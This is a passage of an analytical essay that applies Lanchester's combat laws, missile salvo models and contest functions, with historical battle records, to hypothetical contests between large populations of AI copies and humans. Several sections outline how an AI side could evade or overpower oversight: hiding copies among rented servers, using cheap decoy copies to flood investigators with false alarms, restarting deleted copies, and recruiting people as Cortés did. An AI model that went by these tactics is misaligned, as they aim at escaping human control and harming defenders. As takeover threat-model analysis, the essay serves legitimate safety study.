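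Doubling the hidden side's numbers helps it no more than doubling its quality, because a blind shot is more likely to hit a guerrilla when there are more of them in the same woods. The visible side's strength still grows with the square of its numbers. In the scenarios where AI copies hide among ordinary users and rented servers, if investigators have to search at random, their chance of finding a copy rises with the number of copies, so a hidden population gains less from growth than one fighting in the open.

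### Missiles

Lanchester's equations describe a steady stream of fire in which each shot does a little damage. Missiles arrive in bursts, one hit can disable a ship, and the target can shoot them down. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, therefore calculates the losses from one exchange of salvos:

ships lost by *B* = (*fA* − *gB*) ÷ *h*

Each ship of fleet *A* fires *f* well-aimed missiles, each ship of fleet *B* shoots down *g*, and it takes *h* hits to put one of *B*'s ships out of action. The same formula with the sides reversed gives *A*'s losses.

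Suppose 10 ships meet 5 of the same kind. Each ship fires 3 missiles and can shoot down 2, and two hits disable it. The larger fleet fires 30 missiles, of which 20 get through, twice as many as it needs to disable all 5 opponents. The smaller fleet fires 15, and the larger one shoots them all down.

Giving the 5 ships twice as many missiles lets them disable half of the larger fleet, but all 5 are still lost. Doubling their defenses as well does not save them. If they can also take twice as many hits, each fleet loses half its ships. Hughes states the general result that to match an enemy with twice as many ships, each ship needs double the striking power, defensive fire and staying power. Numbers were consistently the most valuable attribute in this analysis.

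But a large fleet can also lose everything to a smaller one that fires first. If every ship in the example carried 8 missiles instead of 3, the 5 ships could fire 40. The 10 ships would shoot down 20, and the other 20 would disable all 10 ships before they could fire back. Hughes calls such situations unstable and finds that they become more likely as firepower increases relative to the ability to survive. Speed and good information then matter more than having twice as many ships.

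### Chance

In the equations so far, the stronger side always wins. In Kearney and Martin's version, each casualty falls on one side or the other at random, with odds set by the two sides' current firepower. Under the square law, 12 fighters then beat 10 equals only 77% of the time. For larger forces, the chance that side *A* wins is approximately the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below

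½(*aA*² − *bB*²) ÷ √((*a*²*A*³ + *b*²*B*³) ÷ 3)

The top of this fraction is the gap in strength, and the bottom measures the effect of luck. If both sides become ten times larger, the gap grows 100-fold but the effect of luck grows only about 32-fold. By this formula, 120 fighters beat 100 of equal quality about 99% of the time. Twenty ordinary fighters beat 10 of triple quality about 75% of the time, and 200 ordinary fighters beat 100 of triple quality 98% of the time.

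Luck averages out in this way only if the exchanges are independent. Armstrong compared a random version of the salvo model with simulations of 486 scenarios and found that the model generally did very well but was less accurate when the missiles were positively correlated. Copies of the same AI model are likely to be correlated too. If an opponent finds an input that confuses one copy, it may confuse them all, so a side with a million copies could lose as suddenly as a side with ten.

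### Contests that are not battles

Many contests have a winner but no casualties. Economists describe them with contest success functions, which turn the efforts of the two sides into each side's chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, list their uses in advertising, lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, political campaigns, sports and war. The most common form comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If one side puts in effort *N* and the other *M*, the first side wins with probability

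*N*^*m* ÷ (*N*^*m* + *M*^*m*)

The exponent *m* sets how much an advantage in effort raises a side's chance of winning. A side that puts in twice its opponent's effort wins 67% of the time if *m* is 1 and 80% of the time if *m* is 2. Jia and colleagues explain that a low *m* describes a noisy contest, in which extra effort changes the odds only a little. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that an infinite *m* gives Lanchester's result, in which the stronger side is certain to win.

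Quality can enter this formula in two ways. Jia and colleagues multiply each side's term by a coefficient *after* applying the exponent. With *m* = 2, the 100 fighters of triple quality then win with probability 3 × 100² ÷ (3 × 100² + 200²) = 43%. Numbers are squared and quality is not, as in aimed fire. If quality multiplies effort *before* the exponent is applied, the probability is 300² ÷ (300² + 200²) = 69%, and numbers and quality count equally, whatever the value of *m*. A high exponent may therefore mean only that the stronger side usually wins, so it is not in itself evidence that numbers beat quality.

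"Effort" also depends on more than headcount. Jia and colleagues treat it as something each side produces from many inputs, such as the artists, film crews and equipment behind an advertising campaign. If a side doubles its staff but not its equipment, its effort may increase by much less than a factor of two.

Hirshleifer proposes a different formula, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio:

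1 ÷ (1 + exp(*k*(*M* − *N*)))

Here *k* sets how much each unit of lead raises the odds of winning. With *k* = 0.04, a side that leads by 10 units has a 60% chance of winning, whether the efforts are 20 and 10 or 1,010 and 1,000. In Tullock's formula with *m* = 1, its chance would be 67% in the first case and just over 50% in the second.

The ratio form suits a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. Hirshleifer recommends the difference form where there are refuges, imperfect information, and tired or distracted victors. Under those conditions, a side that makes no effort may still keep something, which makes surrender possible. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side puts in about 66 units of effort, and the second does best to put in nothing and keep a 7% share.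 *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* extends the analysis to any number of contestants and finds that, unless the noise is low, at most one of them makes any effort. People who judged a contest with AI systems to be hopeless might likewise stop resisting long before the AI side had won by force.

### More copies or faster ones

These models can illustrate contests involving AI agents but not forecast them, because the quality of an AI agent in a conflict is unknown and no real contest fits the assumptions exactly. They can still help identify when numbers would matter most.

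Suppose that, with a fixed amount of compute, doubling the speed of each copy halves the number of copies *N* that can run, and that a copy's quality *q* is proportional to its speed. The product *qN* is then fixed. Under the linear law, this product is the population's strength, so how the compute is divided doesn't matter. Under the square law, the strength is *qN*² = (*qN*) × *N*, so running four times as many copies at a quarter of the speed makes the population four times as strong.

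On real hardware, running copies faster reduces their number by a larger factor than it raises their speed. By Dean's figures, the same hardware can run 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 that are 30 times as fast. The slower population is then about 15 times as strong under the linear law and about 6,500 times as strong under the square law. The fast copies would still have the advantage where acting first decides the outcome, as in the missile exchange.

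### When a costlier model is worth it

A similar calculation shows when to run a better model that needs more compute. If each copy takes *c* times as much compute, the same budget runs only 1/*c* as many copies. Under the linear law, the better model is the right choice if each copy is more than *c* times as effective. Under the square law, each copy must be more than *c*² times as effective. For a model that needs five times as much compute per copy, these thresholds are 5 and 25.

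The better model is much easier to justify when the cheap model cannot do the task at all, since the quality ratio is then infinite, or when only a limited number of copies can take part. Suppose a company's computer system accepts only 200 connections at a time, and a budget could run either 1,000 cheap copies or 200 better ones. The budget should go to the better ones, even if their advantage is small, because 800 of the cheap copies would sit idle. The exception is a contest that wears copies out, where the idle ones would be useful as replacements.

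A force that mixes strong and weak fighters can be more effective than either kind alone. MacKay shows that under aimed fire, a mixed force's strength is its average quality times the square of its total numbers, if the enemy spreads its fire evenly. Adding 100 harmless decoys to the 100 fighters of triple quality halves their average quality to 1.5 but doubles their numbers, so their strength rises from 30,000 to 60,000. They now beat the 200 ordinary fighters, with 58 real fighters left. An AI side could similarly use copies that need little compute to flood investigators with false alarms while a few capable copies did the damage. This would stop working once the investigators learned to tell the two kinds of copies apart.

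MacKay also considers support troops, which make the fighters more effective without fighting themselves. If effectiveness is proportional to the number of supporters per fighter, strength is greatest when half the force is in support. Strength still rises as the square of the total, because a larger force can keep the same proportions. By the same reasoning, an AI population that needs half its copies as managers and checkers loses a large but constant fraction of its strength. Coordination stops further copies from adding strength only if it needs an ever larger share of the population as the population grows.

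### Copies that share a server

In Lanchester's equations, fighters are lost one at a time, but AI copies that run on the same hardware can all be lost at once. A datacenter with 100,000 copies has a square-law strength of 100,000² if an opponent must defeat each copy separately. If one strike or one switch can stop them all, the datacenter is a single target with the firepower of 100,000 copies, and its strength is 100,000 × 1², a hundred-thousandth as much. Spreading the copies over many sites would recover some of the lost strength.

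The equations assume that neither side gets reinforcements, so they underestimate the AI side when its opponent cannot reach the hardware. An operator can restart a deleted copy from the stored model within minutes, which gives the AI side an almost endless supply of replacements. Deleting copies one by one therefore barely reduces the population. The AI side would lose only through damage to its chips, power or network connections.

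### Who is engaged

The models include only those who take part in the fight, so the result depends heavily on who the opponents are. If 100 million AI agents faced all 8 billion people on equal terms, the people would outnumber them 80 to 1. For the agents to win, each would have to be more than 80 times as effective as a person under the linear law, and more than 6,400 times as effective under the square law. No plausible gain in speed alone would make an agent 6,400 times as effective.

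In a contest over computer security, the agents would face only the few million people who defend networks for a living. If there were 5 million defenders, the same 100 million agents would outnumber them 20 to 1. To match the agents, each defender would have to be 20 times as effective as an agent under the linear law, and 400 times as effective under the square law.

An attacker could make this worse for the defenders by concentrating its forces. Suppose the 5 million defenders work for 100,000 organizations, 50 at each, and the attacker can deal with the organizations one at a time. Under the square law, the defenders' combined strength falls by a factor of 100,000, and about 16,000 agents of equal quality could match them all in turn. This is an extreme case, because real defenders share warnings and software fixes across organizations, which reduces the attacker's advantage.

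Defenders can also run their own agents. If each of the 5 million defenders had 20 agents as good as the attackers', they would match the attackers' 100 million agents and remove their advantage. The defenders could then win, with most of their side made up of agents rather than people.

If AI systems at different companies fought each other as well as people, there would be more than two sides. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi, 2021) extends the unaimed-fire model to such cases. In a free-for-all where every side divides its fire equally among the others, the side with the largest product of quality and numbers wins, even if the others would be stronger together. But if two sides join against a third, the third must be more than twice as strong as both combined to win, because it still has to split its fire between them. Humanity could therefore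 lose to an AI side weaker than its opponents combined, if those opponents failed to cooperate.

### Robots, networks and persuasion

Combat between robots comes closest to Lanchester's assumptions, since machines can aim at and destroy each other one by one. Force size then depends on the number of robots, so a hundred million AI copies with 10,000 armed robots have 10,000 fighters. The other copies can only improve how those robots fight. Horwood, MacKay and Price found that air combat has not followed the square law, although Lanchester expected it to suit aircraft especially well because they can attack from every direction.

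Cheap drones fit the salvo model better because they fly into their targets and are used up. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as more than 130 small attack drones. Even if only one drone in ten succeeded, they would have 13 times the missile's effect. This strongly favors numbers over quality in weapons. But Davis argues that large formations now attract so many drones that forces must stay dispersed until they have suppressed the enemy's drones, and only then gather to attack. Lanchester's case for concentration applies in that short final stage.

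Neither law fits cyberattacks well, because attackers and defenders mostly do not eliminate each other. Much of the contest is a race to find software flaws first. If each searcher has a constant chance per hour of finding a given flaw, the attackers find it first with probability *aN* ÷ (*aN* + *bM*), which is Tullock's formula with *m* = 1. Numbers and quality then count equally, as in the linear law.

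The attackers may need to win only one such race, though. Suppose the defenders are nine times as strong, so they find any given flaw first 90% of the time. If a system has 20 flaws and the races are independent, the attackers find at least one flaw first with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Adding copies helps the attackers less if the copies all look in the same places, as copies of one model may. The defenders' copies could all miss the same flaw for the same reason.

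Persuasion is even less like a battle. An argument does not remove the opposing speaker, and a person who has changed sides can change back, so a contest success function describes persuasion better than either of Lanchester's laws. At first, numbers would help roughly in proportion. With 100 million agents, there is one for every 80 people, and twice as many agents could hold twice as many conversations. But people have limited time to listen. Once everyone willing to talk to an agent has one, additional copies can only compete for the same attention, and any further gain has to come from more persuasive agents.

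## Battle records: statistical tests and historical cases

In principle, records of daily losses can show which of Lanchester's laws real battles follow, because only under the linear law do a side's losses rise with its own numbers as well as the enemy's. Many of the tests use a general formula that the operations researcher Jerome Bracken proposed in 1995, with two exponents, *p* and *q*, that the analyst estimates from the data:

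d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*^*p* *A*^*q*  and  d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*^*p* *B*^*q*

The exponent *p* measures how fast a side's losses rise with the enemy's numbers, and *q* how fast they rise with its own. MacKay divides one equation by the other, which shows that strength is quality times numbers raised to the power α, where

α = 1 + *p* − *q*

The square law has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so α is 2. The linear law has *p* = *q* = 1, so α is 1. The logarithmic law has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, so α is 0. Under this law, each army loses a fixed percentage a day regardless of the enemy's size, and numbers give no advantage.

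### Iwo Jima

J. H. Engel published the first well-known test of the square law in 1954, using the American invasion of Iwo Jima in early 1945. About 21,500 Japanese soldiers defended the island and received no reinforcements. The United States landed 73,000 troops, 54,000 of them on the first day. Engel had a daily count of the Americans still fit to fight, and found that the law could reproduce it closely.

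In Engel's fit, each defender put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day, and each American put 0.0106 defenders out of action. The defenders, who fought from bunkers and tunnels, were about five times as effective per soldier, but the Americans' superior numbers more than made up for this. If all the Americans had landed at once, their square-law strength would have been 0.0106 × 73,000², or about 56 million, compared with 0.0544 × 21,500², or about 25 million, for the defenders.

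But Engel had no daily figures for the Japanese, only their starting strength and the fact that almost none were left at the end. Other laws can match a single falling curve nearly as well. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, cite a 2022 refit of the same battle in which the square law accounted for 99% of the variation in the data (an R² of 0.99), the logarithmic law for 94% and the linear law for 90%.

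The fivefold quality advantage also depends on the law Engel assumed. Under the linear law, the ratio of losses is the ratio of quality. Each side lost a little over 20,000 people, counting wounded Americans as well as dead ones, so the two sides would be about equally effective. Analysts cannot work out both how good the fighters were and how much their numbers mattered from one battle. They need to see similar forces fight at different numerical odds.

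### The Ardennes and Kursk

Daily figures for both sides exist for two larger battles, Germany's offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and the fighting around the Russian city of Kursk in July 1943. The historians at the Dupuy Institute, who built the databases, report that Lanchester's equations failed when analysts tested them on both battles.

Bracken analyzed the first ten days of the Ardennes campaign and found exponents close to the linear law. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fits. Fricker's best fit had a *p* of zero and a *q* of about 5. Taken literally, these values mean that doubling an army would multiply its own losses by about 32 and leave the enemy's unchanged, so the larger army would be weaker. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2005), in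 *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign*, then improved the square law's fit by adding a factor for tactics and a shift in time.

Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, examined how well many pairs of exponents fit each battle and found that a wide range did about equally well. Small changes in method could therefore greatly change which pair fit best. None of the three Lanchester laws fit particularly well or consistently beat the others.

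Lanchester's equations fit the Battle of Kursk somewhat better when only the troops who were fighting are counted. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) extended the earlier tests, and Lucas and Dinges later refitted the equations using only the units in combat on each day. In that refit, the linear law had an R² of 0.62, the logarithmic law 0.54 and the square law 0.29.

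Dean Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, reported by MacKay, gives a *p* of 0.45 and a *q* of 0.75, so α is 0.7. An army that doubles in size therefore becomes only 1.6 times as strong. To match opponents with three times its quality, a side would need 4.8 times their numbers, compared with 3 times under the linear law and 1.7 times under the square law.

| Law or estimate | *p* (enemy's numbers) | *q* (own numbers) | α |
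|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Linear law | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic law | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bracken, first ten days of the Ardennes | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Fricker, whole Ardennes campaign | 0 | about 5 | about −4 |
| Hartley, a range of battles | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.7 |

Liang and colleagues tested the square law more strictly by predicting each day's losses from the figures for earlier days, rather than fitting a whole battle afterward. They made predictions using all the earlier days, the last two, and the last three. For the Americans on Iwo Jima, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.93. At Kursk it was negative in all six tests, from −0.10 for the Soviets to −9.96 for the Germans. A negative R² means that the model's predictions were less accurate than predicting the battle's average daily loss every day.

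This comparison somewhat disadvantages the square law, since nobody at Kursk could have known the average until the battle was over. But the replacement that Liang and colleagues propose essentially projects each side's recent rate of loss forward, without using the enemy's numbers, and it beat the average in every test. Its R² was about 0.98 for the Germans and 0.24 to 0.37 for the Soviets. At Kursk, an army's recent casualties were therefore a better predictor of its next day's losses than the size of the enemy force.

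### Why daily losses reveal so little

The main difficulty is that large armies change size slowly. Suppose an army shrinks by 5% during a battle, from 300,000 to 285,000. The losses it inflicts should fall by 5% if *p* is 1 and by about 10% if *p* is 2. Daily losses can change several-fold when an attack begins or stalls, which hides such a small difference. In the Kursk tests, the square law's predictions of how many troops would remain were off by only 1–3% on average, even though its predictions of losses were worthless. Almost any model gets the total about right, because nearly everyone present on one day is still there the next.

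Analysts also disagree about what to count. Bracken combined soldiers, tanks and artillery into one figure, counting each tank as 20 soldiers and each artillery piece as 40. MacKay objects to such weights because they mix quality into the count of numbers, which the model is meant to keep separate. If a tank is 20 times as effective as a soldier, a force of tanks should have 20 times the square-law strength of an equal number of soldiers. Counting each tank as 20 soldiers makes the force 400 times as strong, because the law squares numbers.

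MacKay suspects that good records and square-law fighting rarely go together. When everyone is firing at everyone, nobody can keep accurate daily figures, and where good figures exist, they probably describe a series of smaller engagements. So the poor results for Kursk don't rule out the square law in a single firefight, though they do count against applying it to the total size of an army spread over a long front. A hundred million AI copies, most of them working on separate tasks, would resemble such an army more than a single firefight.

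### Air battles

The Battle of Britain in 1940 offers a better test, because the number of aircraft in action varied greatly from day to day. In *Lanchester Models and the Battle of Britain* (2011), Ian Johnson and Niall MacKay fitted the general formula to daily sorties and losses from mid-August to the end of October. British losses rose with the number of German sorties to the power 1.2, and German losses with the same number to the power 0.9. The number of British sorties did not appear in the best fit for either side.

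On these estimates, twice as many German sorties meant 2.3 times the British losses and 1.9 times the German losses, so the ratio of British to German losses rose by about 23%. Under the square law, it would have doubled. Flying more British sorties does not seem to have improved the ratio for Britain, although this is hard to establish because British controllers sent up fighters in response to German raids, so the two sides' sorties rose and fell together.

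Horwood and colleagues found the same asymmetry between attack and defense across several air campaigns. They argue that air forces have overlooked it because their doctrine favors concentrated attacks. The asymmetry may arise because attackers decide how much fighting takes place, and defenders outside a raid's path contribute nothing that day. If so, defenders in a contest over computer networks could also have large numbers that rarely count.

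### The three-to-one rule

Military planners have long used a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. A 3:1 advantage is enough unless each defender is more than nine times as effective as an attacker under the square law, or more than three times as effective under the linear law. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (Liang and Zhong, 2025) adds random losses to the square law and finds that whether the rule holds depends mainly on the two sides' relative effectiveness and how many losses they will tolerate.

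The largest body of evidence began with a database of 601 battles that the historian Trevor Dupuy's organization completed for the US Army in 1984 (Bader, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 1986, *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE) Data Enhancement Study (CDES)*). According to an AI-written summary that the Dupuy Institute reproduces in *AI and the 3-to-1 rule (AI issue #4)*, Army analysts examined 598 battles from 1600 to 1973. Attackers with at least three times the defenders' manpower won 74% of the time, but fewer than a fifth of attackers had that advantage. Attackers with between two-thirds and three times the defenders' manpower won 58–63% of the time.

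Numbers seem to matter more in the Dupuy Institute's data on individual engagements. The institute lists 50 World War II engagements in which the attackers had at least half the defenders' strength but did not match it, and the attackers won 30% of them. In the institute's figures on force ratios, attackers won more than half the time at odds between even and 1.5 to 1, and 83% of the time between 2.5 to 1 and 3 to 1. The rate fell to 65% between about 4 to 1 and 6 to 1, then rose to 100% in the 22 cases above 8 to 1.

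An attacker with five times the defender's strength probably isn't really worse off than one with three times. The institute points out that its data include probing attacks in which a large force committed only a single battalion. Commanders also bring more troops against positions they expect to be strong and avoid attacks they expect to lose, so the win rates don't show how a battle would have gone if the commander had brought twice as many troops.

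Casualty figures are a more direct test of the square law. If two armies are equally good and one is three times as large, the law predicts that the larger one will suffer a third of the smaller one's losses. The institute compared force ratios with loss ratios in 243 battles from 1600 to 1900, and in later battles, and found little support for this prediction.

Trevor Dupuy himself still counted numbers as part of an army's combat power, along with terrain, surprise and the quality of its troops. In a 1987 book that the institute quotes, he argued that whenever an outnumbered force won, its "combat power was greater than that of the loser." The claim is hard to test if analysts infer an army's quality partly from the battles it won. Its useful part is that the larger army can be expected to win only if all else is equal, which was rarely true of real armies.

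### How forces are used

The political scientist Stephen Biddle makes the strongest case that numbers don't decide battles. In *Military Power* (2004), he finds that standard measures of a country's strength, such as the size of its population, economy or armed forces, predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars about as well as a coin toss. Technology was not a much better predictor, and how each side used its forces mattered most.

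Biddle calls the successful method the "modern system." Attackers move in small groups from cover to cover while others fire to keep the defenders' heads down. Defenders spread out, hide, and hold reserves well behind the front so that a breakthrough in one place does not end the battle. Soldiers who cannot do these things are exposed to modern firepower, and sending more of them mainly gives the enemy more targets.

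In July 1944, after a very heavy aerial bombardment, the British attacked German positions near Caen in Normandy with more than 1,000 tanks, several times as many as the defenders had. The tanks advanced in dense columns with little infantry support, and a deep German defense stopped them. But in March 1918, German infantry without any such superiority broke through British trenches that had held for years, because the attackers had learned to advance in small groups and the British had crowded too many men into their forward positions. A theory based on numbers and equipment would have predicted the opposite results.

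Biddle's result is about the skills of whole organizations, which armies take years to build. An AI population might acquire such skills much faster, since a method that works for one copy can be given to every copy. But the copies would first have to find a good method, and until they did, a larger population might only repeat the same mistake more often.

### Outnumbered winners

Well-known battles cannot show how often the smaller side wins, because historians remember many of them for their surprising results and rarely write about small forces that larger ones defeated easily. But these battles do show how large the difference in quality between two forces can be.

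At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops with machine guns, artillery and gunboats fought about 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, most of whom charged across open ground. More than 10,000 Mahdists and about 50 of their opponents died, a ratio of about 200 to 1. Under the linear law, the Mahdists would have needed 200 times their opponents' numbers to match them, or about 5 million soldiers. Under the square law, their opponents' quality advantage would have been about 400 to 1, because they inflicted these losses with about half as many men, and the Mahdists would have needed about half a million soldiers to match them. These figures are very rough, but an army of either size would have been far larger than the Mahdist state could feed or bring within range.

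A later battle shows how much can depend on the losing side's errors. On February 26, 1991, during the Gulf War, an American cavalry troop with 9 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles ran into a much larger Iraqi armored force near a map line called 73 Easting. In 23 minutes the troop destroyed 28 tanks, 16 personnel carriers and 30 trucks without losing a vehicle. The Americans had thermal sights that worked through a sandstorm, but their technology had its full effect only because the Iraqis had neither dug proper positions nor posted guards ahead of them. Biddle, who studied computer reconstructions of the battle, found that American losses rose sharply if the simulated Iraqis did both.

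Modern weapons do not always defeat larger numbers. On January 22, 1879, about 20,000 Zulus, armed mostly with spears, attacked about 1,800 British and allied troops at Isandlwana in southern Africa. The British had modern rifles and two field guns, but their line was too long and thin, and the Zulus went around it. More than 1,300 of the defenders died. That evening, 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus attacked a mission station at Rorke's Drift, which about 150 men had fortified with biscuit boxes and sacks of grain. The defenders held out all night and lost 17 men.

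The odds were 11 to 1 at Isandlwana and more than 20 to 1 at Rorke's Drift. The weapons were the same, so the different outcomes must come from how many Zulus could fight at once. They could reach the British from several sides on the open ground at Isandlwana, but at the Rorke's Drift barricades only a small part of the force could get close enough to use its spears.

### The conquistadors

Some groups have taken over empires much larger than themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the AI 2027 scenario, cited such cases in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec Empire, which had several million people, fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had tens of thousands of soldiers camped nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque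 seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with a few thousand men.

Kokotajlo concludes that a group can take over a large part of the world with only a moderate lead in technology and experience, especially when its opponents are already in disorder. An AI system might therefore succeed well before it surpassed humanity in every respect.

The usual objection is that the Spaniards did not win alone. When Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and many tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other peoples who hated Aztec rule. Smallpox had killed much of the city's population and one of its emperors. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father, and the Incas had just fought a civil war over the succession.

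This objection is strong against the idea that a few hundred Europeans defeated millions of people by fighting better, but weaker against Kokotajlo's conclusion. Disease does not explain the Portuguese conquests, and the Spaniards' native allies did not end up in charge, even though they outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. The Spaniards gained numbers by persuasion and then kept control of the coalition. An AI system that recruited people this way would not need many copies of itself, so the conquistadors are a better precedent for Karnofsky's single escaped copy than for his hundreds of millions of copies.

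### Replacing losses

On the Eastern Front in World War II, the side with more people eventually won despite much heavier losses. Germany and its allies invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 with well over 3 million troops, more than the Soviets had near the border. By the end of the year, the Soviets had lost about 3 million soldiers killed, captured or missing, roughly as many as they had started with in the west. But they kept raising new armies, and by mid-1944 they had more than 6 million troops at the front, while the Germans had about 2.5 million. About 8.7 million Soviet soldiers died in the war, many of them in captivity, and perhaps 4 million Germans died on that front.

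Population was only part of the reason. The Soviet Union also built far more tanks than Germany, received trucks and food from the United States, and benefited from German losses on other fronts. Its commanders improved greatly between 1941 and 1944. The case most clearly supports the idea that numbers help a country survive heavy losses, since a smaller country that lost 3 million soldiers in six months would probably have had no chance to learn from its mistakes.

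No army in any of these battles could copy its members. New soldiers need months of training and usually know less than those they replace, so an army that grows quickly or suffers heavy losses tends to get worse. A new AI copy starts with all the skill of the original, so the tradeoff between a large army and a good one may be much weaker for AI. Soldiers also run away or surrender, and most defeated armies stop fighting long before everyone is dead. AI copies might keep fighting, in which case the losses at which human armies gave up would be a poor guide to how many losses an AI population could withstand.

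### RAND's jets and drones

The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) applies the square law to the question of whether AI will favor quantity or quality in weapons. Its historical example is the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which faced large numbers of propeller-driven American P-51s in 1945. RAND compares 92 jet sorties with 1,415 P-51 sorties and estimates that the jet was nine times as lethal.

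By April 1944, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Coming of the German Jets*, Germany's conventional fighters were inferior to the American ones and outnumbered six or eight to one. The jet was meant to solve this problem. It was fast enough to get past the escorts, but it came too late and too few were available. American pilots learned to attack jets during takeoff and landing, when they were slow. This tactic is easier for a side with spare aircraft to watch enemy airfields.

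The Americans had 15 times as many sorties, so the square law gives them about 26 times the jets' strength. But the linear law also predicts an American win, since 1,415 is well above 9 × 92 = 828. The case therefore cannot show which law applies. Even if the sorties had all met in one battle, which they did not, the result would rule out only an α below about 0.8.

RAND then describes a future battle, which ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarizes. One side has 300 autonomous fighters, and the other has 950 cheaper drones, each a ninth as effective. Under the square law, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. Under the linear law, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300 = 2,700 and the drones' is 950, so the fighters win easily with more than 190 left.

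The choice of law also decides which force is the better buy. RAND estimates that a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter. For a quality disadvantage of nine to one:

- Under the square law, the drone force needs three times the numbers and costs about 64% as much as the force it matches.
- Under the linear law, it needs nine times the numbers and costs 1.9 times as much.
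- With Hartley's α of 0.7, it needs about 23 times the numbers and costs nearly five times as much.

The battle data weaken RAND's example considerably. Horwood and colleagues found that air combat has not followed the square law, and the fits to ground battles are mostly closer to the linear law or below it. The example also takes its price and its quality ratio from different pairs of aircraft, so a Valkyrie might be worth more than a ninth of a J-20, or much less.

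RAND gives other reasons to expect AI to favor mass. An aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support. An air force can store it for years like a missile instead of flying it constantly to keep pilots in practice, and commanders can risk losing it. These savings could make large forces affordable even under the linear law, if the cost advantage grew beyond nine to one. RAND treats a ninefold quality advantage as about the most a side can expect against a sophisticated opponent. The advantage can be much larger against an unsophisticated one, as it was at Omdurman.

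The same report finds that AI could help weaker forces hide by coordinating decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. Burdette also expects local units to keep much of their freedom to decide, because they have information that headquarters lacks and that better AI there would not supply. In cybersecurity, AI may help defenders more than attackers if it removes most flaws from software before anyone uses it, because an attacker's extra AI copies would then have little to find. Overall, Burdette advises the US military to use AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience."

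### Ukraine and precise mass

The war in Ukraine is the best current evidence on large numbers of cheap weapons. Ukraine counted more than 800,000 drone strikes on Russian targets in 2025, or 80% of all its attacks, Aviation Week reports. That is about 2,200 strikes a day, or nearly four per mile if spread along a 600-mile front.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls this development "precise mass". Armies used to choose between many cheap shells, most of which missed, and a few expensive missiles that hit. Cheap navigation, cameras and software now let them buy accurate weapons in very large numbers. Davis compares the effect to the rise in demand for coal when coal engines became more efficient and people found many new uses for them. Precise mass is weak evidence that numbers beat quality, because the drones are effective only when each is both cheap and accurate. Unguided rockets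 in the same numbers would achieve far less.

Defending against cheap drones can cost more than attacking with them. In the war that began in February 2026, Iran launched thousands of drones and missiles within days, and Aviation Week reports that the United States often used a $1 million missile to stop a $20,000 drone. The defender then spends 50 times as much per shot as the attacker, and the missiles also take longer to build. An attacker with many cheap drones can win this kind of contest by exhausting the defender's missile stocks, even if nearly every drone is shot down.

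Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, argue that large quantities of cheap, expendable drones could let the US military deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. In such a war, the side with fewer people would have more weapons, so whether the larger side won would depend on whether an analyst counted people or weapons.

Yet huge numbers of drones have not given either side in Ukraine a decisive advantage. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* reports defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon's finding that mass-produced drones have replaced much of the artillery and almost ended unobserved movement along a static front. Both armies have drones and have learned to avoid gathering in the open. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, argues that drone swarms could help attackers advance again, but only with a clear plan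 for using them. This is close to Biddle's view of earlier wars.

Pilots and radio links also limit what the drones can do. *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2024) reports that most drones in the war still had a human pilot and became useless if they lost contact. Both sides jammed each other's signals heavily, and loss rates were very high. Doubling drone production could not double the number of attacks unless the army also found enough pilots and clear frequencies.

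Ukrainian developers had begun to get around the jamming with software that takes over for the last part of the flight. In a test that Scharre watched, the pilot chose a target and let go of the controls, and the drone flew into the target. The software only had to keep the same patch of pixels in the center of the camera's view. Drones that could also find their own targets would need far fewer pilots, so their number could grow as fast as factories could build them. They would also no longer depend on a radio signal that an enemy can jam. But if they all ran the same software, a disguise that fooled one drone could fool thousands.

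## Experiments with animals, games and crowds

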